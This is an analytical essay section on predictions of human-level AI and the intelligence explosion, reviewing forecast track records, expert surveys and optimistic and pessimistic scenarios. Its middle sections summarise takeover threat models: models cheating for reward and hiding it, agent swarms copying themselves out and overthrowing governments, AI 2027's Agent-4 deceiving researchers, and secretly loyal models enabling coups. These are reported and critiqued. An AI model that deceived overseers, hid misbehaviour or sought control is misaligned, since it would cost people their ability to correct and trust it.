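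Forecasts of computer hardware were more accurate than forecasts of machine intelligence. Turing expected computers in about 2000 to store around a billion binary digits. An ordinary desktop computer of that year had roughly that much memory, but it could not hold a convincing conversation. Moravec estimated that matching a brain would take about ten trillion calculations a second. Supercomputers reached that speed in the early 2000s, well before the date he had predicted, but they were no closer to thinking like people. He later raised his estimate of the brain's computing power and gave 2040 as the date when robots would match humans.

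Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, offer an explanation. Some progress comes from "grind", the combined effort of many engineers, which tends to be steady and fairly predictable; their main example is Moore's law. Other progress depends on unpredictable insights. A forecast that AI will arrive once computers are fast enough therefore works only if no new insight is needed, and they found that forecasters often failed to argue for this. Their example of an unpredictable insight was a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which they suggested was probably not close. Levent Alpöge and Claude announced one fourteen years later, so insights can evidently come sooner than expected as well as later.

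Müller and Bostrom asked for probabilities, so their survey is harder to judge right or wrong. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They sent the question to about 550 people, and 170 replied. Many respondents had attended conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI, so the sample was far from neutral. Only 29 of the hundred most-cited AI authors replied. Their median date for an even chance of such a machine was 2050, ten years later than the overall median.

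Nothing met the definition by 2022, which is consistent with the one-in-ten chance respondents gave it. When asked which approaches might contribute most to such AI, 48 per cent chose cognitive science and only 40 per cent chose artificial neural networks, the technology behind today's models. They also gave a median chance of 10 per cent that superintelligence would follow within two years of a machine that could do most jobs. The AI Futures forecasts of November 2026 assume a much faster takeoff.

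### Is AI always twenty years away?

Doubters joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala tested this idea on 95 dated predictions made since 1950. Of the 62 they classed as expert predictions, 21 (34 per cent) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, which they called weak evidence that experts favour that range. The 33 non-expert predictions and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They concluded that experts had no visible advantage over non-experts.

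They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", a theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The predictions did not fit the theory. Of the 55 for which they could estimate when the forecaster would die, only 12 fell within five years of that date.

The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to rest on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column recording how someone reached a prediction as a record of whether that person was an expert. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong counted the predictions again by profession. People working specifically on AGI put 54 per cent of their predictions 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 36 per cent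 for everyone. Some clustering therefore remains, over a wider range of years, but the claim that experts are no better than anyone else has lost its support.

The resemblance to failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it seems. By 2012, a prediction made in 1990 could have failed if it named 2000 but not if it named 2040, so failed predictions are mostly those that named early dates, however good the forecasters were. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes this objection and compares predictions from before and after 2000, which gave similar waiting times. This suggests that forecasters were not learning much over time, although a sensible person with very little information might also keep giving the same waiting time.

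The early enthusiasts may not have been typical of their field. All six pre-1980 predictions in the database expected AI in under thirty years. But when the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, the median answer among 63 respondents was fifty years, or about 2022. His survey offered no choice between twenty and fifty years, so the true median could have been somewhat earlier. Even so, his respondents were roughly as cautious as those in later surveys.

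Forecasts made in 2026 break the old pattern of putting AI twenty years away, which would now mean 2046. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say 2027. The nearer date doesn't make them right, but they will soon find out whether they are, a risk few earlier forecasters took.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Over the past five years, forecasters who predicted particular test results have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. They expected the best AI system to score about 13 per cent by mid-2022 and about 50 per cent by 2025. The best system reached 50 per cent in 2022.

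Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Asked when an AI would achieve a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, the median superforecaster said 2035 and the median expert said 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025. In Todd's comparison of more recent forecasts with results, superforecasters underestimated progress the most, which suggests that they had not fully corrected the error.

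These misses matter because the questions had clear answers and short deadlines. Armstrong and Sotala cite research showing that experts judge best when they get quick feedback, which people predicting human-level AI almost never get. If capable forecasters underestimate AI even on questions they can check within a year or two, their much later dates for AGI deserve some suspicion too.

But a forecaster can underestimate test scores and still be right that AGI is far off. Few people in 2021 would have expected an AI that wins Olympiad gold to need supervision on ordinary office work. Moravec made a similar mistake, since the thing he could measure arrived early without the ability he expected to come with it.

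*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has AI surpassing the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months later. In August, its authors judged that progress had been a little slower than the scenario, at 70 to 90 per cent of its pace. At 90 per cent, AI would reach that point after about 26 months, in June 2027, and at 70 per cent after about 33, in January 2028. METR's report on Anthropic has since led the authors to expect faster progress.

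A revised forecast is easy to mistake for a failed one. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that several news articles about its authors' shift to later dates contained "substantial errors". Users of the prediction site Metaculus also moved their dates later during 2026. In late July their median was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a system that meets a stricter definition. Either date could prove too early or too late, and a revision in either direction does not establish when the event will happen.

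### How much a bad record proves

Until superintelligence arrives, every past date predicted for it will have been wrong, whether it is one year away or a thousand. The number of failed predictions is therefore weak evidence of when it will arrive. The reasons they failed are more useful, because anyone can check whether a new forecast repeats the same mistakes. Earlier forecasters treated a hardware trend as a trend in intelligence, or assumed that a feedback loop would keep working.

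A missed date should also change a well-constructed forecast only slightly, though someone who had been certain of that date would have to start again. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median estimates were a 10 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2022 and a 50 per cent chance by 2040. Someone who agreed with both estimates would, once 2022 had passed without it, lower her estimate for 2040 to 44 per cent.

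Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the record of past predictions gives strong grounds for "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" in any AI timeline. Adding uncertainty to a forecast of 2045 makes both 2030 and 2070 more plausible. A forecast of 2027 leaves few earlier years, so nearly all the added uncertainty falls on later ones. The record is therefore stronger evidence against the shortest timelines than against longer ones, but it doesn't rule out 2027.

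## Do they expect utopia or catastrophe?

I. J. Good began his 1965 paper with the claim that "the survival of man" depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. By 1998 he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", according to an autobiographical note reported in James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013). He had come to think that international competition would keep people from stopping the machines. He still believed in the machine's powers, but no longer counted on it being "docile enough" to control, a condition he had set in his own paper.

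Optimists and pessimists still share Good's premise that a machine could out-invent everyone, but they disagree about his proviso that it be docile. If the machine did as it was told, people could use its inventions, but otherwise they would face a rival they couldn't beat. Good also left open whom the machine would obey, and one that perfectly obeyed five people could be very bad for everyone else.

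### Merger, medicine and robots

Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI, which would avoid the problem of making it obey them. According to Fortune, he expects human-level AI around 2029. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he writes that during the 2030s, microscopic robots would enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to computers in the cloud. People would then do part of their thinking on hardware they could keep expanding, and by 2045 their intelligence would have grown a millionfold.

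Nobody has built such a robot. Elon Musk's company Neuralink first put an implant into a person in January 2024. The device required surgery and had 1,024 electrodes, one for every 84 million of the brain's approximately 86 billion neurons. Even with faster computers, it will still take years to show that a device is safe inside healthy people. Kurzweil's dates also leave sixteen years between human-level AI and the merger. If AI could improve itself within months, superintelligence would arrive long before anyone could merge with it, and people would need it to be docile in the meantime.

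Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a much more detailed account in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He argues that this wouldn't transform the world in days, because cells take time to grow, some data don't exist yet, and laws and habits change slowly. He asks how much extra intelligence would help in each field.

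Amodei thinks AI would help biology a great deal. He estimates that more than half of all progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as CRISPR, which edits genes. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly. The discoveries also often come long after they became possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. Amodei concludes that the main limit is a shortage of talented researchers, so AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He expects this to bring prevention or treatment for nearly all natural infectious diseases, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

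Some of Amodei's predictions go further than his own reasoning supports. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year, and suggests that AI could cut cancer deaths by 95 per cent or more. But at that rate, 50 to 100 years of progress would cut them by 64 to 87 per cent, and a 95 per cent cut would take nearly 150 years. His lifespan estimate is weaker. He argues that because life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, another century of progress could double it again. As he acknowledges, however, the earlier gain came mainly from preventing early deaths. It did not require anyone to live longer than the oldest people already did.

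The main bottleneck is testing on people. Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months. If a very effective drug takes about a year from start to finish, researchers could make about five attempts in five years and learn from each one. This is a good answer for infections and some cancers, but not for ageing if researchers must follow patients for ten years to see whether a drug works. Amodei can only hope that AI will find early signs in the body that predict the result.

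Other believers find Amodei too cautious. They ask why AI would stay near the level of the best humans for five to ten years when it could be designing its own successors. He says in a footnote that it probably will design them, but that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

Sam Altman puts more weight on cheap labour. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he expects intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s. People would build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots would then run the mines, trucks and factories that make more robots, and the chip plants and data centres that AI needs. Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he thinks society will grow rich quickly enough to cope. He also expects the change to feel gradual, writing in a passage that TechRadar quotes that "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens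 slowly".

This loop would be slow. Robots that doubled in number every year would take ten years to go from a million to a billion, and twenty if each doubling took two years. Power stations and chip plants could delay them further. But the more serious gap in the essay concerns Good's proviso. Altman says that the world must first solve the alignment problem and then spread superintelligence widely, but he doesn't explain how to do either. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz complains that Altman is trying to reassure readers that everything will be fine when, by default, it clearly will not be.

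### How people could lose control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) begins with how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves as they want, rather than writing it line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers what goals the system has.

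Training selects for behaviour, so the aims it produces may match the intended ones only loosely. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes and gave them a taste for sugar and sex. Their descendants invented artificial sweeteners and contraception, which satisfy those tastes without supplying energy or producing children. An AI could likewise behave well throughout training and still pursue something quite different once it had more options.

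Whatever a superintelligent AI's goals were, it could probably achieve them more fully if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. It might harm people without hating them, by using the land, energy and materials that they need. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to win any conflict, though they don't claim to know how, just as a weak chess player can be sure of losing to a strong program without being able to predict its moves. Engineers normally learn from failures, but if a system that can kill everyone failed, nobody would be left to learn from it.

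In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei agrees that such a system could take over the world if it chose to, but disputes that training will inevitably make it choose to. The pessimists, he writes, mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof and assume that an AI will pursue one narrow goal with perfect consistency. Anthropic's researchers have found instead that models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among them.

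This is a strong objection to certainty. If the argument needs five steps and each is 90 per cent likely given the ones before, the conclusion is only 59 per cent likely. But 59 per cent would still be an appalling risk, and Amodei doesn't dismiss the danger. He thinks a messy system could go wrong in many ways without a general drive for power. It might have learned to rebel from science fiction, take a moral idea to an extreme, or conclude that it was playing a video game in which it had to defeat everyone else. Testers might not see the problem beforehand, since models behave differently in different circumstances.

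Paul Christiano has made similar arguments, but on a much shorter timescale. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind ChatGPT, and joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that once AI did all the research, six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the previous nine years. Developers would then have superintelligent systems that were trained to maximize reward and might have a motive to undermine anyone who might interfere.

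In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) define a takeover as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and a president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. According to three public lectures given in Toronto in November, current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to hide it better. Christiano thinks the July attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

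*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the scenario that Christiano fears. A swarm of agents inside an AI company gains control of the company and copies itself to the outside world. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that depends on the internet and overthrow the US government. Christiano thinks this could plausibly happen within six to twelve months, though he is very uncertain about the timing. He also worries that companies couldn't safely slow down halfway, because if one stopped for safety reasons, a rival state could steal its methods and carry on. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

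Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, except for the timing, this is close to what Christiano might have described in 2016. So the theory is old, and the recent evidence bears mainly on two parts of it: that AI can speed up AI research, and that models trained for reward will break rules to get it. There is much less recent evidence on whether such models would form a lasting plan to overpower people.

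Zack Korman, a cybersecurity expert who once feared extinction, doubts that people would lose everything at the first attempt. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, a debate recorded by Shapira, he expects security failures to do real harm but to give people many chances to learn and stop. The Hugging Face attack partly supports him, since people noticed and contained it. But his argument depends on the attackers being weak enough to catch, and a fast intelligence explosion would leave little time between failures that people can survive and ones they can't.

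### When the machine obeys

The third danger on Amodei's list is that a dictator or a company could build the country of geniuses, keep control of it, and use it to dominate the world. This could happen even if the AI does what it is told.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how this might happen in a democracy. Anyone seizing power has always needed help from many people, and soldiers or officials who refuse to cooperate can bring a coup down. If AI systems did their work, a leader would no longer need their consent. Leaders could order AI systems to be loyal to them personally. Someone inside a company could secretly train a model to serve him, and that loyalty might persist after the army adopted it. Or a few people might have sole access to systems far better than everyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

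Alignment research doesn't protect against such a coup, and better alignment could make one easier, because a perfectly obedient system would never refuse an illegal order. An AI that refused some orders would be harder for a tyrant to use, but also harder for anyone to correct if its judgement was wrong. Developers therefore can't satisfy Good's proviso just by making the machine as docile as possible.

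### The two endings of *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* combines most of these dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote it as a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each of its AI systems to build the next. China steals one of the models early in 2027. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The company runs hundreds of thousands of copies at about fifty times human speed, so each does roughly a year of human work every week.

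OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that Agent-4 has been deceiving them about its safety work and intends to make its successor loyal to it. The evidence is inconclusive, and China's best project is only a couple of months behind. After someone leaks the findings to the press, a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

In the "race" ending, Agent-4 stays in use and designs Agent-5, which serves Agent-4's aims while making itself indispensable to the government. The American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty that looks like peace but serves the AIs. Robots build factories rapidly, and for a while people are rich. In 2030 the AI kills humans with biological weapons because they are in its way.

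In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4. Researchers cut off communication between its copies, catch it lying and shut it down. They go back to an older model and build new systems that reason in plain English, which people can read. The US government also brings rival companies' computing power into the project, so that the project can slow down without losing its lead. The new systems become superintelligent but stay obedient, America makes a deal with China, and people grow rich and spread into space.

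Even in the happy ending, a small committee controls the most powerful technology in history, and things turn out well partly because its members don't abuse it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say they are not recommending this ending. The plot makes the dispute easy to follow, but it gives one meeting more weight than a real meeting is likely to have. A real company would make hundreds of smaller decisions about security, testing and deployment, and a mix of good and bad ones could lead to an outcome that neither ending describes.

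### What a 10 per cent risk means

Many of the people who fear catastrophe estimate its probability. Common Dreams reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity. Amodei said at an Axios event in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10 per cent, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*.

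This autumn the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries about the risk of an AI catastrophe. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and still others said nobody knows enough to estimate it.

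| Who | When | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament, median | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| Amodei | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Hinton | Reported November 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | None given | 10–20% |
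| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills everyone | A decade | Over 10% |
| Christiano | September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | 4%; 15% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | About 10% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover, if developers go as fast as they can | None given | About 50% |
| Three Chalmers professors | Autumn 2026 | Extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control | Before 2050 | 60–80% |

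The top two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters and experts discussed the question for months and their estimates still differed by a factor of eight.

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from people answering different questions. Extinction is worse than a takeover, which people might survive, and things could go "really, really badly" without either. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Christiano giving "maybe 20 percent" for a year in which misaligned AI leaves people dead, enslaved, or caught up in the damage. That is double his figure for a takeover because it covers more outcomes.

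He also changed his mind: in September he put the one-year risk at 4 per cent, but two months later he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. If people then had even odds of keeping control, the risk would be about 17 per cent, which fits his remark that it would be well over 10 per cent if developers took no precautions that slowed them significantly. Someone who agreed with him about everything else but thought superintelligence only 5 per cent likely within the year would put the risk at 2.5 per cent. The estimate therefore depends as much on the forecaster's timeline as on any view about how AI behaves.

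These figures are subjective estimates, not measured frequencies. An insurer can say that a certain kind of house has a 1 per cent chance of burning down in a year because, among thousands of similar houses, about one in a hundred has burned down each year. There are no past cases of superintelligence to count. Christiano himself says there is no model or set of comparable cases to turn to, and that "any number we give is an expression of someone's subjective opinion".

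Surveys that collect many such opinions still don't measure the risk. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. One randomly chosen group estimated the chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 5 per cent. Another group estimated the chance of the same outcome happening because people couldn't control AI, and their median was 10 per cent, although this narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. The difference in wording evidently changed the median by 5 percentage points, as much as the first group's entire estimate.

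Events will not quickly show who is right, either. Suppose you trust two forecasters equally, and one puts the risk over the next year at 10 per cent and the other at 1 per cent. If the year passes safely, you should trust the second only slightly more, at 52 per cent to 48. The numbers are still useful for telling people how worried someone is. A reader who sees "10 per cent" learns that Christiano thinks the danger is much greater than most people accept from any technology, which they would not learn from the word "possible".

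### What lies between

If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the other 90 per cent includes futures that fall short of utopia, such as those in which AI advances slowly, cures some diseases, makes a few companies extremely rich and puts many people out of work. Amodei's list of dangers includes mass unemployment and extreme concentration of wealth, which could happen even if nobody loses control of AI or seizes power. In a passage quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he predicts that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Benefits and harms can also occur together, since the same system might extend life for people who can pay and help a government watch everyone else.

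People can expect rapid self-improvement without expecting disaster. Prakash Narayanan, a commentator and podcast host, expects AI to begin improving itself within a year, yet he puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero", according to Shapira, in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. He thinks that competition among many AI systems, and the need for someone to pay for every data centre, would stop any one system from taking control of the future. Competition may well make that less likely, but zero is far too confident, since rivals sometimes collude and wars between them can be catastrophic for everyone else.

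*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for a middle path between utopia and catastrophe. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread the way other important technologies have.

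Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products and the adoption of those products. A better model can appear overnight, but a hospital that wants to use it must check that it is safe, retrain staff, change its procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes. Electric motors took decades to raise productivity substantially because factory owners first had to rebuild their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, though it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. They expect adoption to lag behind invention by decades where mistakes can kill.

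Slow adoption is also part of their answer to the fear of a takeover. A company wouldn't give an AI control of anything important until it had proved reliable in smaller jobs, and a system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail at those before it got that far. Companies can also limit what a system has access to, monitor it and keep the ability to shut it off, as they do with other dangerous equipment.

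*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a July 2025 reply by Scott Alexander and his *AI 2027* co-authors, pointed out that doctors, lawyers and programmers had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. More importantly, it argued, an intelligence explosion would not need hospitals or factories to adopt AI. An AI company could use its own systems for research on the day it finished training them. METR's findings at Anthropic strengthen this reply, because the acceleration METR measured took place inside an AI company, the kind of organisation with the fewest obstacles to adopting AI.

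The believers also dispute the idea that AI would have to earn people's trust. They argue that a deceptive system would pass the small tests to get the bigger job, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without being granted access. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that ordinary security would have made the attack much harder.

In late 2025 members of both groups wrote a joint essay agreeing that AI would remain a normal technology until it reached a strong form of AGI, and that strong AGI arriving in the near future would not be normal. They therefore disagree mainly about whether such a system is close. Mother Jones says OpenAI's November research on its own progress supports a middle view, in which AI surpasses people in many fields and transforms society without runaway progress. This is the only one of these futures that doesn't depend on an unproven feedback loop,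 but it does require the recent acceleration to level off.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) argues that an AI that improves parts of its own software under human direction is a long way from one that keeps improving by itself. He compares AI with attempts to create life in a laboratory, where chemists can make many of a cell's components but, after seventy years, still can't get them to sustain one another. He also asks what a machine would have to optimise to invent calculus or the theory of evolution. That is a good question for anyone who expects AI to reinvent science, but it is less reassuring about a takeover, which might require only exceptional skill at hacking and persuasion.

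### Who gains from the extremes

Klainerman finds it odd that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a public statement in 2023 about the risk of extinction and then kept building the technology. Critics see a commercial reason for such warnings. Quartz described Amodei's 2026 warning as coming "from a podium built out of venture capital". In the critics' view, saying that a product might end the world helps persuade investors that it is very powerful. If superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does, the company that takes the danger most seriously can also claim that it should be the one to build it.

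Utopian promises serve the companies more directly. Amodei acknowledged in 2024 that AI companies that dwell on the benefits can sound like propagandists, and wrote that he disliked hearing their leaders talk like prophets. Critics of the whole movement also compare them to prophets. Futurism's Joe Wilkins asked why Christiano sits on OpenAI's board if he believes its products might kill everyone. Christiano answered in his September statement that OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably if it rose to the occasion. He may be right, but dozens of people have given the same reason for joining an AI company, and the AI race has continued.

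The companies' motive to exaggerate doesn't make the warnings false, and some warnings come from people who don't work for them. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and Yudkowsky and Soares want the companies to stop. The companies' interests are a reason to ask for evidence that outsiders can check, especially when the person giving the warning also sells the product.

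According to Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, broadly agreed with the warning that Meta's Alexandr Wang issued in November. But he pointed out that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. Fithian wants democratic governments to set the agenda instead of the industry.

The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that no superintelligence is coming. "The risk isn't the software. It's the technofascists," she wrote. On this view, the argument over utopia and extinction distracts from how powerful people can already use AI to watch whole populations, manipulate opinion, monitor workers and automate weapons, none of which requires an intelligence explosion or a machine that escapes human control.

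Prescod-Weinstein's worry overlaps with the fear of an AI-enabled coup, since both are about people misusing AI that obeys them. Those who fear coups expect much more capable systems and a sudden seizure of power, while she describes something gradual that has already started. Limits on surveillance and on who may control military AI would help against both. But she may be wrong that superintelligence isn't coming, and those limits would do little to restrain an AI that obeyed nobody.

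## Who shares the belief, and is it a forecast or a faith?

In surveys, AI researchers disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is coming. Belief is strongest inside the companies that build the most capable systems, and some of their founders first encountered the idea in a small movement that called itself Singularitarian. That history helps explain why critics call the belief a religion, an ideology or a sales pitch.

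### A movement that lost its name

The movement grew out of the Extropians, a group formed in California in the late 1980s around a magazine and later an email list. They hoped technology would let people live indefinitely, enlarge their minds and settle in space. One of them, who wrote as Mark Plus, defined a "Singularitarian" in 1991 as someone who believes in the concept of a Singularity. The word soon came to mean an activist who works to bring about the Singularity.

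Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had taken part in the Extropians' discussions, published *The Singularitarian Principles* in 2000. He described the Singularity as a secular, non-mystical event that would benefit the world and that its supporters should work towards. In the same year he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky, now the best-known pessimist in the field, at first wanted to speed up the Singularity, but within eight months he began to worry that a very intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent.

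From 2006 to 2012 the institute ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that began at Stanford with the support of Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, the year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. They used the occasion to meet Thiel, who became one of their first investors. In 2012 the institute sold the summit to Singularity University, a training company that Kurzweil had helped found. The institute then renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

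The label went out of fashion, but Fisher and Severini argue that the ideas survived without it. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, distances himself from the Singularitarians but treats exponential progress as beyond doubt. He attributes the process to "technology", whereas Kurzweil said the universe itself was driving it. Sam Altman wrote in 2021 of "Moore's Law for everything" and an "unstoppable" future. The chief executives who announced the Singularity in 2026 revived a word that people around them had stopped using more than ten years earlier.

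Interest in the idea now extends well beyond the old movement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from AI companies, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It also has Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, three of the most eminent academics in AI, and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves. Signing the paper means they think the question deserves an answer, but not necessarily that they predict an explosion.

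### What researchers told the surveys

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the latest round of a survey that Katja Grace and her colleagues have run since 2016. The first round, published in 2017, had 352 respondents, all of whom had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and included a direct question about the intelligence explosion. Respondents judged the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Of those who answered, 29 per cent thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21 per cent thought the chance about even, and 50 per cent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

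Those figures don't show when respondents expected an explosion, because the question was about what would happen once AI already does the research. Someone could answer "quite likely" and still expect to wait a hundred years. Some of the doubtful half may also have expected progress to speed up, since a researcher who thought AI would make it five times faster should also have answered "unlikely". All of the respondents answered years before ChatGPT was released.

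The latest AI Impacts survey came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,052 replied. It analysed 1,580 replies after removing people invited by mistake. The combined forecast gave an even chance that by 2042 there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, so it moved 19 years earlier in eight years.

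The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records (superforecasters). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the panel's answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The question defined AGI strictly, as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median forecast for when was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. An expert who held both median views would give AGI only a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

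The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, and they gave much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22 per cent thought AGI already existed and another 24 per cent expected it within two years. For recursive self-improvement, the figures were 26 and 21 per cent.

Another survey, conducted by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society, for a 2025 report, asked about methods instead of dates. It drew 475 responses, two-thirds of them from academics, according to The Decoder. More than three-quarters of respondents agreed that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI (The Star's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (2025)).

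| Survey | When they answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, first round | 2016 | If AI does nearly all research, progress becomes over ten times faster within five years | 29% likely; 50% unlikely |
| AI Impacts, fourth round | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Even chance by 2042 |
| The same | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | Even chance by 2098 |
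| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks | 22% say it exists; 24% say within two years |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | AI helps to build a better version of itself, which can continue with little human input | 26% say it exists; 21% say within two years |

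### How wording moves the answer

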